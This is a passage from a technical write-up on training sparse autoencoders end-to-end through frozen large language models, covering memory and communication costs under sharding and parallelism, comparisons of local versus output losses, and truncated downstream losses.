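$$(1 - d) + 3d = 1 + 2d .$$

For an SAE in the middle of the 70B model, this is 280 GB per step. Each of the eight devices already stores an eighth of it and receives the other 245 GB.

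Checkpointing needn't add to this volume, because one gathered copy of a layer can serve both the recomputation and the backward step. The original run can also share a gather with the run that contains the SAE if the program runs each downstream layer on the original activations in no-grad mode, then on the altered ones, before discarding the gathered weights. This lowers the volume to $1 + d$, or 210 GB. Putting both versions in one batch would save the same gather, but PyTorch would then store activations for the original version too, doubling the activation memory.

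Whether gathering slows training down depends on the number of tokens per device. Each weight takes 2 bytes to send and about 2 operations per token to use. If a device performs $C$ operations per second and receives $B$ bytes per second, computing with a layer takes longer than gathering it when the number of tokens exceeds

$$\frac{7}{8} \cdot \frac{C}{B} .$$

For an A100 at half its peak speed, this is about 550 tokens at 250 GB per second, a plausible rate within one server. It is about 5,500 tokens at 25 GB per second, the rate of one 200-gigabit network adapter per GPU, which Korthikanti and colleagues had between their servers. Neither figure depends on the model's size.

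These thresholds change the earlier advice to shrink micro-batches before turning on checkpointing. With sharded weights, the devices normally gather the model again for each micro-batch, so four micro-batches require four times the communication. Over a slow network, checkpointing with larger micro-batches can therefore be faster. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes ZeRO stage 3 as inefficient on slow connections or with small batches.

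*Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) reports timings for a 70B Llama model on 128 A100s, with the weights split over groups of 16 and one example per GPU. The forward pass took 4.5 seconds and the backward pass 15.7. Based on computation alone, the backward pass would take at most about three times as long as the forward pass, even with trainable weights and full recomputation. Communication probably explains much of the extra time, since the paper lists network bandwidth as a bottleneck.

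FSDP can split the frozen model's weights within each server and keep one copy per server. The servers then exchange only the SAE's gradients over the slow network between them. If the model were trainable, they would also have to combine their gradients for every model weight.

### Tensor and sequence parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the computation inside each layer. All the devices work on the same tokens, and each one handles some of the attention heads and some of the MLP's neurons. The devices then add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce. They send each other only activations and their gradients, not weights.

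With $t$ devices, Korthikanti and colleagues give the storage for a trainable GPT-style layer as

$$sbh\left(10 + \frac{24}{t} + 5\,\frac{as}{ht}\right) \text{ bytes per device.}$$

The 10 units that don't shrink belong to tensors that every device keeps in full: the inputs to the normalizations, the inputs to the first matrices of attention and the MLP, and two dropout masks. Freezing removes 4 of these units and 10 of the 24 divided ones, which leaves

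$$sbh\left(6 + \frac{14}{t} + 5\,\frac{as}{ht}\right) .$$

With FlashAttention and no dropout, this becomes $sbh(4 + 16/t)$. On eight devices, each stores 6 units instead of 20.

Sequence parallelism divides the remaining tensors by token position, so each device normalizes only an eighth of the tokens. For a trainable layer, the total becomes

$$\frac{sbh}{t}\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right) ,$$

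and for the frozen layer without dropout it is $20sbh/t$. Korthikanti and colleagues replace each all-reduce with two half-steps that together move the same amount of data. A trainable layer also needs an extra gather in the backward pass to rebuild the inputs of its first matrices. Only weight gradients use those inputs, so a frozen layer doesn't need this gather.

The table compares the methods for an SAE in the middle of Llama-3.1-70B on eight devices, with all downstream activations stored. The weights take 17.5 GB per device in every row.

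| Method | Tokens per step, all devices | Downstream activations per device | Data received per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP, 8,192 tokens per device | 65,536 | 79 GB | 245 GB |
| FSDP, 1,024 tokens per device | 8,192 | 9.9 GB | 245 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | 8,192 | 19.3 GB | 75 GB |
| Tensor and sequence parallelism | 8,192 | 9.9 GB | 75 GB |

For the same total number of tokens, FSDP needs no more activation memory than tensor and sequence parallelism used together. Unlike FSDP, they can divide a single long text across devices. They can also split the logits by vocabulary, which reduces one 32-bit logit tensor for 8,192 tokens from 4.2 to 0.5 GB per device.

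The amount of data moved between devices grows with the number of tokens under tensor parallelism but not under FSDP. By this count, FSDP moves less data once the devices together process more than about 27,000 tokens per step. Tensor parallelism's communication is also harder to overlap with computation, because the next operation usually has to wait for the sum. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore describe tensor parallelism as limited to small groups of GPUs with fast connections. Freezing the layers doesn't reduce this communication, because the all-reduces carry activations and input gradients, which a frozen layer still needs.

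If tensor parallelism runs with checkpointing but without sequence parallelism, every device stores a copy of the same layer inputs. *ZeRO* instead splits the inputs across the devices and gathers them when the backward pass needs them. In its example of a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 devices, this reduced the checkpoints from 33 GB to 2 GB per device.

### Pipelines and CPU memory

Pipeline parallelism gives each device a block of consecutive layers and sends only the residual stream from one device to the next. For 8,192 tokens in the 70B model, that is 134 MB per boundary. If one batch goes through at a time, each device stores activations only for its own layers, but the other devices are idle while one is computing.

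Sending several micro-batches through in succession reduces idle time but uses more memory. Korthikanti and colleagues show that with $p$ stages, the first stage has to store activations from its $L/p$ layers for $p$ micro-batches, which takes as much memory as storing all $L$ layers for one micro-batch. With a frozen model, the stages before the SAE store nothing for the backward pass. By the same argument, the first stage after the SAE stores the equivalent of all $L - l$ downstream layers for one micro-batch.

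Equal stages also divide the work unevenly. Each step makes three passes through a downstream layer but only one through an upstream layer, so the upstream devices would be idle about two thirds of the time. Giving the upstream devices more layers balances the work but distributes the weights unevenly.

Frozen weights can also stay in CPU memory until the GPU needs them. PyTorch's offloading option copies each device's slices to the GPU before every gather. For trainable weights, it also copies gradients back to the CPU and runs the optimizer there, but frozen weights don't need either step.

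A single GPU can use the same idea. For an SAE in the middle of the 70B model, it would copy 280 GB per step, which takes 11 seconds at 25 GB per second. An A100 at half its peak speed needs about 15 seconds to compute a step with 8,192 tokens, so most of the copying could overlap with computation. With 1,024 tokens, the computation would take under 2 seconds and the GPU would be idle most of the time. The GPU would need roughly 32 GB to hold two layers, the output matrix, the checkpointed activations, the SAE and a chunked loss.

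### Frozen and trainable weights in one unit

The older version of FSDP joins all the weights in a unit into one long tensor before splitting it. In one mode, the weights in each unit must be either all frozen or all trainable. The other mode allows a mix, but PyTorch advises against it because the gradients then take as much memory as if nothing were frozen. With low-rank adapters in every layer of a 70B model, this could add about 17 GB per device. Putting the trainable weights in their own units avoids the extra memory. The newer version splits each weight tensor separately, which relaxes the restriction on mixing frozen and trainable weights.

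The older version also used to keep frozen layers gathered for the whole backward pass, because it discarded a layer only once its weight gradients were ready, and a frozen layer never produces any. For the 40 downstream layers of the 70B model, that would take 68 GB on every device. PyTorch's *[FSDP] Reshard frozen params in backward* fixed this by discarding a frozen layer once the gradients of its inputs are ready. An unexpected rise in memory during the backward pass may be a sign of an old PyTorch version.

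### Hooks in sharded layers

With FSDP, each device has the complete activations for its own tokens, so a hook that reads or replaces an activation works as it would on one device. But outside a layer's forward and backward passes, each device has only its slice of that layer's weight matrices, so a hook that applies the output matrix to an intermediate activation would need to gather that matrix first.

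The software gathers the weights when the program calls `model(input)`, but not when it calls `model.forward(input)` directly. The newer version lets the program call `unshard()` first, or register another method to trigger the gather. The older version doesn't support running only part of a sharded unit, such as a layer's MLP. It also doesn't work with double backward passes, which compute gradients of gradients, according to PyTorch.

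Every device has to take part in each gather. If a hook on one device skips a layer or runs an extra forward pass because of the text that device is processing, the others can wait forever. Any decision that changes which layers run should be the same on every device.

With tensor parallelism, a hook inside a layer may receive only some of the heads or neurons, or a partial sum. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire avoided this by reading the residual stream just after the model adds the MLP's output, when the devices have already combined their results. Every device then has the same complete vector, so only one needs to save it. With sequence parallelism, however, each device would have only its share of the tokens at that point.

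### Replicating or sharding the SAE

An SAE for a 70B model is large enough to matter. The file for Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* takes 4.3 GB, which is what 65,536 features would need at the model's width of 8,192 in 32-bit precision. Training such an SAE with Adam takes 17.2 GB, almost as much as each device's slice of the frozen model. On eight devices, the options are:

| Arrangement of the SAE | Memory per device between uses | Data received per device and step |
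|---|---|---|
| Full copy on every device | 17.2 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Full weights, but split gradients and optimizer state | 5.9 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Everything split | 2.1 GB | 11.3 GB |

The middle option corresponds to ZeRO stage 2 and saves most of the memory without extra communication. Splitting everything adds little compared with the 245 GB for the frozen model. A device still needs room for the SAE's complete weights and gradients while the SAE runs, but the SAE's backward pass comes after the downstream layers have released their activations.

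PyTorch's `ignored_params` setting keeps chosen weights whole on every device, but it also stops FSDP from combining their gradients. A program that uses it for the SAE has to average the gradients itself. Otherwise each device trains a different SAE on its own texts, and PyTorch raises no error.

Researchers who train SAEs for many layers can put different SAEs on each device. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* copies every SAE to every GPU by default, which is described in its documentation as "very memory inefficient", but it can also assign the SAEs for different layers to different GPUs. With this second setting and the model in 8 bits, training an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B takes at most 48 GB on each of eight GPUs. This setup suits a local loss. With an output loss, the reconstruction has to return to the device running the model before the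 next layer can start, so devices may have to wait for each other.

*Llama Scope* (2024) combined several kinds of parallelism to relieve the SAE's own memory bottleneck on Llama-3.1-8B. Lower precision is another option. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire reports fitting an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single GPU by reducing the precision of everything except the optimizer state. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Training an SAE of that size at Gemma's width would take 77 GB in ordinary 32-bit precision.

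### Practice on models with 70 billion parameters or more

Recent projects have often avoided backpropagating through a sharded model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B in 16 bits on one H200 GPU for inference and steering. The weights nearly fill the GPU's 141 GB of memory, leaving almost no room to store activations for backpropagation. The paper trained its SAEs on 7B and 8B models.

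Goodfire used tensor parallelism to split Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, across eight GPUs. The engineers saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 TB after compression, and then trained an SAE on them. Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten servers needed about six hours to process all 3 billion. Training the SAE with a local loss let Goodfire use software built for fast inference.

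*Activation Oracles* (2025) backpropagated through Llama-3.3-70B to train low-rank adapters that teach the model to answer questions about its own activations. It stored the weights in 8 bits, about 73 GB, and put a full copy on each of four H200s instead of sharding the model. Only the adapters' gradients then had to move between GPUs, and training took about 90 GPU-hours. Switching the adapters off let the same copy produce the activations to explain, so a second model wasn't necessary. An end-to-end SAE could use the same arrangement if the researcher accepts the small change that 8-bit weights make to the model.

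Some trained components are as large as the model they explain. In *NLA Models*, kitft published natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into text and back. For layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B, the part that writes the text has 71 billion parameters and the part that rebuilds the activation has 47 billion. If all these weights were trainable, they would need about 1.9 TB at 16 bytes each, so the trained parts would also have to be split across devices. SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders* lists Megatron, NVIDIA's library for tensor and pipeline parallelism, and the newer version of FSDP as part of the training software.

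## Using the output loss throughout training or only at the end

An SAE can train on a local loss for most of a run and switch to the output loss for the last few percent of the training text. This shortens the run because most steps skip the downstream layers. It doesn't reduce peak memory, because every step with the output loss still stores activations from all of those layers.

### End-to-end training on GPT-2 small

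The founding experiment on end-to-end training comes from Braun and colleagues, who trained SAEs at three depths of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They compared a local loss, an output loss, and an output loss with squared errors at the later layers added:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output+later}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat x_k - x_k \rVert_2^2 .$$

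The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the later-layer errors. Each run used about 410 million tokens of web text.

A common measure of an SAE's quality is its loss gap, the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. For SAEs before layer 6, those trained with either kind of output loss had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss gap at the same number of active features per token. The table compares individual runs, with the average number of active features in parentheses. Layer numbers start from zero, so an SAE before layer 2 has ten layers after it.

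| Position of the SAE | Local loss | Output loss | Output loss and later-layer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| Before layer 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| Before layer 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The advantage looks smaller before layer 10, partly because the SAE trained on the output loss alone had fewer active features there. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because doubling the training text or enlarging the SAE from 46,080 to 76,800 features didn't noticeably improve results with the local loss.

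The output loss did make training slower. These are the times for one run on a single A100 GPU:

| Position of the SAE | Layers after it | Local loss | Output loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | 10 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 3.3 |
| Before layer 6 | 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 2.4 |
| Before layer 10 | 2 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 1.9 |

The ratio falls as the SAE moves toward the output. Local runs become slower because they compute more upstream layers to get the SAE's input, while output-loss runs become faster because the second forward pass and the backward pass cover fewer layers.

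The extra time is roughly four hours plus 28 minutes for each downstream layer. Much of the four hours probably goes to the output head. GPT-2 small's output matrix has as many weights as 5.5 of its layers, and each step multiplies by it three times. Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix has as many weights as 2.4 of its 32 layers, so this fixed time would be a smaller part of the total.

Adding the later-layer errors lengthened a run by only 4 to 8 minutes, because training with the output loss already computes those activations. In the Llama-3.1-8B example, with an SAE after layer 16 and 8,192 tokens per step, storing the original residual stream at each later layer as a target would take about 1 GB of extra memory.

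The GPUs had 80 GB of memory, and batches that needed 40 GB or less already kept them fully busy, so memory wasn't the limiting factor in these experiments. The slowdown therefore came from the extra computation. A larger model could also need checkpointing or several GPUs.

### Side effects of training on outputs alone

If the output loss is the only reconstruction term, the activations between the SAE and the output are free to change. Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with similar loss gaps and found that the SAE trained on outputs alone had much larger squared errors at every later layer than the local SAE. The model was reaching similar predictions through different internal activations.

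Part of the difference is that the reconstructions were too short. The table gives their average length as a fraction of the original activation's length, leaving out the first token of each text.

| Loss | Before layer 2 | Before layer 6 | Before layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Output | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Output and later-layer errors | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

LayerNorm makes this possible because it removes a vector's overall scale. Suppose the reconstruction is $cx$, where $x$ is the original activation and $c$ is less than 1. The next block then computes the same result $u$ as it would from $x$, but adds it to a shorter vector. The block after that receives

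$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(cx + u) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\!\left(x + \frac{u}{c}\right).$$

With $c = 0.15$, the new block's output has almost seven times its normal weight relative to the earlier residual stream. The shrinkage therefore changes the balance between layers even when the final prediction stays about the same. Normalizing the activations before comparing them made the SAEs trained on outputs look much more accurate, but they still matched the original activations less well than the local SAE did, so shrinkage explains only part of the mismatch.

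Two local SAEs with different random seeds learned similar features, but two SAEs trained on outputs alone learned quite different ones, even though their loss gaps were about the same. Many sets of features can evidently produce the same predictions, so it would be risky to treat the features from a single run trained on outputs alone as the model's own.

Adding the later-layer errors removed much of this freedom. In the last layers, the squared errors were almost as small as the local SAE's, and the features were similar across seeds. Before layer 6, this version used about 15,000 different features over the whole dataset, compared with 26,000 for a local SAE with a slightly larger loss gap. In an automated test, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict where it would be active. By this measure, the features were at least as interpretable as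 the local ones. However, the reconstructions were still too short.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) included baseline SAEs trained only on the output KL. In one version, reconstructions replaced the activations of tokens in the middle of a text, but the loss covered only the tokens after them, so the gradient could reach the SAE only through attention. This version needs logits only for the later tokens but still has to store activations from all the downstream layers.

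### Switching losses near the end

Braun and colleagues suggested using local SAEs as starting points for end-to-end training, since the features learned with later-layer errors were fairly similar to the local ones. Karvonen tested how short the end-to-end phase could be. The SAEs trained on 500 million tokens in total, with squared error alone for the first 475 million and this loss for the last 25 million:

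$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \left( E + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL} \right), \qquad E = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{E}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}} .$$

The factor $\alpha$ makes the two terms equal in size. The two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so without $\alpha$ one would have to tune their balance for each model and layer. It also keeps the total as large as the squared error was before, so the learning rate and any sparsity penalty from the first phase still work.

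The program has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant in the backward pass. Otherwise $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ is just another way of writing $E$, and the gradient of the KL term cancels almost completely. With $\alpha$ held constant, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\, E \left( \nabla \log E + \nabla \log \mathrm{KL} \right),$$

so reducing the KL divergence by 1% counts as much as reducing the squared error by 1%.

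The short phase closed 20–50% of the loss gap. On Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs that kept the $K$ largest features for each token, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at $K = 40$, 80 and 160 in about half the time. At $K = 20$ it did worse, and the loss was still falling when training ended. Very sparse SAEs may need a longer second phase or a different learning rate. At $K = 160$, training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, so the output loss was less useful there.

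A short phase may be enough because the remaining errors have a simple common cause. Karvonen found that a rank-2 adapter, which can change the SAE's weights only in a very limited way, gave more than half the benefit of training the whole SAE. A small trained transformation after the SAE gave about 60% of that benefit. Combining such methods with training the whole SAE added little, so they probably corrected mostly the same errors.

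Some of the loss gap can also be closed without backpropagating through the downstream layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured loss gaps of 0.08 to 0.24 nats in nine models, then let the highest-variance direction of the activations bypass the SAE. This reduced the gap by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 5% in Gemma-2-2B, so in Gemma the output loss must be correcting mainly other errors.

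*AnyBottle* (2026) also uses an output loss only at the end. It takes an SAE already trained on images and fine-tunes a copy for each dataset, using the KL divergence between a classifier's outputs for the original and reconstructed activations. If the SAE feeds directly into a small classifier, the gradient passes through only a few small layers, so the output loss needs little memory.

### Counting the computation

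Karvonen points out that training with an output loss means giving up three conveniences of local training: shuffling activations from different texts, reusing stored activations for several SAEs, and stopping the model at the SAE's layer. For six SAEs in the middle of a model, Karvonen estimates that running the model can take up to 48 times as much computation with an output loss. This is the product of a factor of 4 for two forward passes and a backward pass, 2 for not stopping early, and 6 for running the model separately for each SAE.

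The factor of 4 is based on a backward pass taking as much compute as two forward passes, but through frozen layers it takes only about as much as one. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate for a backward pass that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second forward pass and the backward pass also need to cover only the layers after the SAE, and six SAEs that train on the same texts can share the original forward pass. The next table applies these corrections one after another.

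| Assumption | Model computation relative to local training |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 48 times |
| A frozen backward pass costs one forward pass | 36 times |
| The second forward pass and the backward pass cover only the downstream half | 24 times |
| All six SAEs share the original forward pass | 14 times |

Karvonen's own timing fits the lower compute estimate better. The corrected count puts an output-loss step for an SAE in the middle of the model at two full forward passes of compute. A step in the local phase took one, because the experiment didn't stop the forward pass early. A run that uses the output loss for 5% of its steps averages 1.05 forward passes per step, compared with 2 for a run that uses it throughout, which matches the measured time saving of about half. If each output-loss step took four forward passes of compute, the saving would have been about 70%.

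These ratios leave out the SAE's own computation, which is the same for both losses. The next table includes it for SAEs with 65,536 features after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The figures count multiplications by weights. They assume that local training stops early and reuses activations, and that each SAE's output-loss steps run separately.

| Training method | One SAE | Six SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Local loss only | 1 | 1 |
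| Output loss for the last 5% of the text | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Output loss throughout | 3.5 | 8.8 |

### Effects on the features

A small loss gap doesn't guarantee useful features. Karvonen also scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests for particular interpretability tasks. SAEs trained with both losses throughout had similar loss gaps to SAEs that used the output loss only at the end, but scored notably lower on several tests. One was RAVEL, which tests whether changing the features for one attribute of a thing, such as the country a city is in, leaves its other attributes unchanged.

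The short phase gave mixed results. Karvonen took existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and trained them for another 15 million tokens with both losses. The SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty became much better at RAVEL and at representing a known concept with a single feature, but worse at a test of removing a misleading association from a classifier. SAEs that keep the $K$ largest features changed less, improving on the misleading-association test and getting worse on RAVEL.

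The lower scores may be partly due to unshuffled batches, which have less variety because tokens from the same text are related. Karvonen tested this by running the short phase with batches of 2 and of 32 texts. The SAEBench scores hardly differed, which suggests that small batches do little harm there. The test doesn't rule out an effect over a full end-to-end run.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the loss gap. It compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some parts frozen, such as the decoder. Both had similar prediction losses and KL divergences, but the ordinary SAEs were better at representing known concepts with a few features. Training on an output loss can therefore improve the usual measure of quality without improving the features to the same degree.

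### Training only the decoder

Zeng and colleagues briefly trained only the decoder of their SAE, ScopeSAE, on the output loss. They did this to test an unusual property of the SAE, not as part of their method. ScopeSAE takes each token's activation from the layer that matters most to the next-token prediction, as estimated from gradients. After local training on about 100 million tokens, Llama-3.2-1B predicted text better from ScopeSAE's reconstructions than from the original activations, with a loss 0.20 nats lower.

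They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder for about 20 million more tokens on the squared error plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the loss gap rose from −0.20 to +0.07. The output loss brought the predictions closer to the original model's but made them worse predictions of the actual text. This is the right behavior if the goal is to explain the model, but matching the model and minimizing prediction loss are different targets.

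The KL figures are probably totals over texts of 512 tokens, which would make them 0.97 and 0.19 nats per token. If the training loss used the same totals, its KL term started at about 50, while the squared error was about 0.24. The KL term would then have determined the training almost completely, which Karvonen's factor $\alpha$ is designed to prevent.

There is some evidence that the decoder is the right part to train. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, the decoder's weights changed more than the encoder's during the short phase. In the fourth, a smaller ReLU SAE, the encoder's weights changed more.

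Freezing the encoder also keeps each feature's activity on a given activation the same, so descriptions of when the features are active remain valid. Only the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction can change.

### Adapting the model around a fixed SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark train low-rank adapters that change the language model around a fixed SAE. Their method reached the same loss as end-to-end training 2 to 20 times faster and with up to 130 times fewer backward passes through the model. The time saving is smaller, presumably because training the SAE with a local loss beforehand takes up most of the remaining time.

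The method also works with several SAEs in the model at once. The errors of one SAE change the input to the next, so the adapters have more to correct than with a single SAE.

The main objection is that the result describes a modified model. If the adapters are only in layers after the SAE, the features are active on the same tokens as before, but the later layers respond to them differently. A circuit traced through those layers may not exist in the original model. Adapters before the SAE can change the features' activity too. If the SAE has no fixed limit on the number of active features, these adapters can also lower the loss gap by activating more of them, which makes the SAE less sparse.

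Karvonen compared both arrangements with the short output-loss phase on Gemma-2-2B. Adapters in all layers did slightly worse than training the SAE, and adapters only in the later layers, which change the model less, did much worse. For explaining an existing model, training the SAE seems the better choice, since it reduced the loss gap more and left the model unchanged.

### Peak memory in the output-loss phase

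If a run uses the output loss for a fraction $p$ of its text, its total time and peak memory are

$$T = (1-p)\, T_{\text{local}} + p\, T_{\text{output}}, \qquad M = \max(M_{\text{local}},\, M_{\text{output}}) .$$

$T_{\text{local}}$ and $T_{\text{output}}$ are the times a whole run would take with each loss. Reducing $p$ from 1 to 0.05 saves most of the extra time, but peak memory is the same for any $p$ above zero.

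In the Llama-3.1-8B example, the local phase needs roughly 20 GB for the weights of the first 16 layers, the SAE with its optimizer state, and a few feature tensors. An output-loss step needs about 44 GB, even with a chunked loss.

Training fewer weights in the second phase reduces only part of this. The table shows the two items that change, assuming 8,192 tokens per step and no checkpointing. The adapters have rank 16 and are applied to every weight matrix in the named layers.

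| What trains on the output loss | Stored activations of the model's layers | SAE and adapters, with gradients and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| The whole SAE | 16.1 GB | 8.6 GB |
| The SAE's decoder | 16.1 GB | 5.4 GB |
| A rank-2 adapter on the SAE | 16.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Adapters in the 16 layers after the SAE | 22.0 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Adapters in all 32 layers | about 44 GB | 2.8 GB |

Adding adapters to the model increases the memory needed for stored activations because training each one requires the input to its matrix. With adapters in all layers, the gradient also has to pass through the layers before the SAE. Training adapters in all 32 layers takes more memory than training the entire SAE, even though the adapters have far fewer trainable weights.

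Using the output loss only in a short final phase does reduce the computation that other memory-saving methods add. Recomputing every downstream layer would add about 21% to the multiplications of a run that uses the output loss throughout, but only about 3% to a run that uses it for the last 5% of the text. A researcher could also train the SAE with a local loss on a small GPU and move it to a larger one for the final phase.

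Smaller batches also reduce memory use. Karvonen ran the short phase on one or two texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. In the Llama example, the downstream activations for two such texts would take only 4.0 GB.

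## Stopping the loss a few layers later

An output loss uses so much memory because the gradient has to cross every layer after the SAE. A researcher can shorten that path by comparing activations a few layers after the SAE instead of comparing predictions. This reduces peak memory and running time, but it also changes the loss, so the SAE may learn different features than it would with an output loss.

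### The truncated downstream loss

Let the SAE sit after layer $l$, and let the horizon $k$ be the number of later layers that the loss passes through. The altered run starts from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x_l$ and continues through layers $l+1$ to $l+k$. The loss compares the result with the original activation at the same place:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \lVert \hat x_{l+k} - x_{l+k} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

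A variant adds up the errors at every layer on the way, with a weight $w_j$ for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{0:k} = \sum_{j=0}^{k} w_j\, \lVert \hat x_{l+j} - x_{l+j} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

With $k = 0$ and $w_0 = 1$, both are the ordinary local loss. If $w_0 = 0$ and the sum runs through nearly all the remaining layers, it becomes the later-layer term that Braun and colleagues added to their output loss. They left out the SAE's own layer so that the SAE could drop features that the later layers don't use. A truncated loss has no KL term, however many layers it includes.

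Each training step first runs the original activation through the $k$ layers in no-grad mode to get the target, then runs the reconstruction through the same layers with gradient tracking on. The backward pass starts from the gradient $2(\hat x_{l+k} - x_{l+k})$ and reaches the SAE after $k$ layers.

Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so with $\delta = \hat x_l - x_l$ the difference at the target is

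$$\hat x_{l+k} - x_{l+k} = \delta + \sum_{i=l+1}^{l+k} \big( u_i(\hat x_{i-1}) - u_i(x_{i-1}) \big) .$$

The first term is the SAE's own reconstruction error, and the sum is the later layers' response to that error. With $k = 1$, the sum has only one term, so the loss stays close to the local loss unless that layer's response is large.

### Memory and running time

The memory formula for the downstream layers still applies, with $k$ in place of $L - l$:

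$$M_k = 2Nk\,(4h + 2h_{kv} + 3f) \text{ bytes}.$$

With an SAE after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 tokens, backpropagating from layer 20 takes 4.0 GB, compared with 16.1 GB from the final layer. The loss needs no logits, which saves another 36 GB compared with an ordinary KL loss, or about 2 GB compared with a chunked one. Both the original and the altered run stop after layer 20, so the last 12 layers and the output matrix, 6.3 GB in all, don't have to be on the GPU.

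| Loss | Stored downstream activations | Whole training step | Multiplications, relative to the local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ($k = 0$) | 0 GB | 18 GB | 1 |
| $k = 1$ | 1.0 GB | 19 GB | 1.1 |
| $k = 4$ | 4.0 GB | 24 GB | 1.5 |
| $k = 8$ | 8.1 GB | 29 GB | 2.1 |
| Output loss, in chunks | 16.1 GB | 44 GB | 3.5 |

The totals include an SAE with 65,536 features and one tensor of feature values, so a real run needs somewhat more.

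Activation memory alone is a weak reason to truncate the loss. Gradient checkpointing reduces the output loss's stored activations to 2.1 GB, less than a four-layer horizon needs without checkpointing, and keeps the gradient exact. Saving time is a better reason, because a checkpointed output-loss step takes about 4.2 times as many multiplications as a local step, compared with 1.5 times for $k = 4$.

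Truncation helps most with models that don't fit on one GPU. If the researcher has saved the activations after layer $l$ to disk, the GPU needs only the next $k$ layers, which also compute the target. In Llama-3.1-70B, four layers have 6.8 GB of weights and store 7.9 GB of activations for 8,192 tokens. Together with the SAE, that fits on one 80 GB GPU without sharding or quantization. The whole model has to run forward only once, to produce the saved activations.

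### What a short horizon misses

For small errors, the two losses can be written in a similar form. Let $J_k$ be the derivatives of the activation at layer $l+k$ with respect to $x_l$, and $R$ the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the activation at layer $l+k$. The derivatives for the whole path are then $J = R J_k$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_k \approx \delta^\top J_k^\top J_k\, \delta + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top J_k^\top \big( R^\top F R \big) J_k\, \delta .$$

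The matrix $R^\top F R$ describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction at layer $l+k$. The truncated loss omits this matrix and weights every direction at that layer equally. The local loss has the same problem at layer $l$. Increasing $k$ includes more of the model in $J_k$, but even at the last layer the loss lacks $F$, the sensitivity of the output probabilities.

A small example shows two ways in which the ranking of errors can go wrong. Suppose the residual stream holds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two layers follow the SAE. The first layer adds $-a/2$ to $a$. The second adds $-a$ to $a$ and $4b$ to $b$. Neither changes $c$, and the output head ignores it. The SAE can make an error of 0.3 in $a$, 0.1 in $b$ or 0.6 in $c$. If the output's sensitivity to both $a$ and $b$ is 1, the errors cost:

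| Measured by | Error in $a$ | Error in $b$ | Error in $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, $k = 0$ | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Squared error, $k = 1$ | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Squared error, $k = 2$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence at the output | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Only the error in $b$ changes the output. With $k = 1$, it looks like the smallest of the three errors because the layer that amplifies it comes after the last layer the loss covers. With $k = 2$, the loss includes the amplification, but the error in $c$ still contributes more to it than the error in $b$ because the error in $c$ is larger.

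The first token of each text in GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like $c$, and its activation is very long. When Braun and colleagues trained on outputs alone, its reconstructions had only 11% of the original length before layer 6 and 8% before layer 10. When they added the squared errors at later layers, the reconstructions had 99% of the length at both places. The predictions evidently didn't depend much on that length, but an error in it adds a lot to a squared-error loss.

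Stopping the loss early can also miss errors that attention carries to later tokens. Suppose a text introduces a person by name, and an attention head ten layers after the SAE copies the name when the person comes up again. If the SAE slightly distorts the representation of the name and $k = 4$, the loss includes only the small error at the name's own position. It doesn't include the wrong prediction many tokens later, because the head that copies the name comes after the layers the loss covers.

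### How errors grow after the SAE

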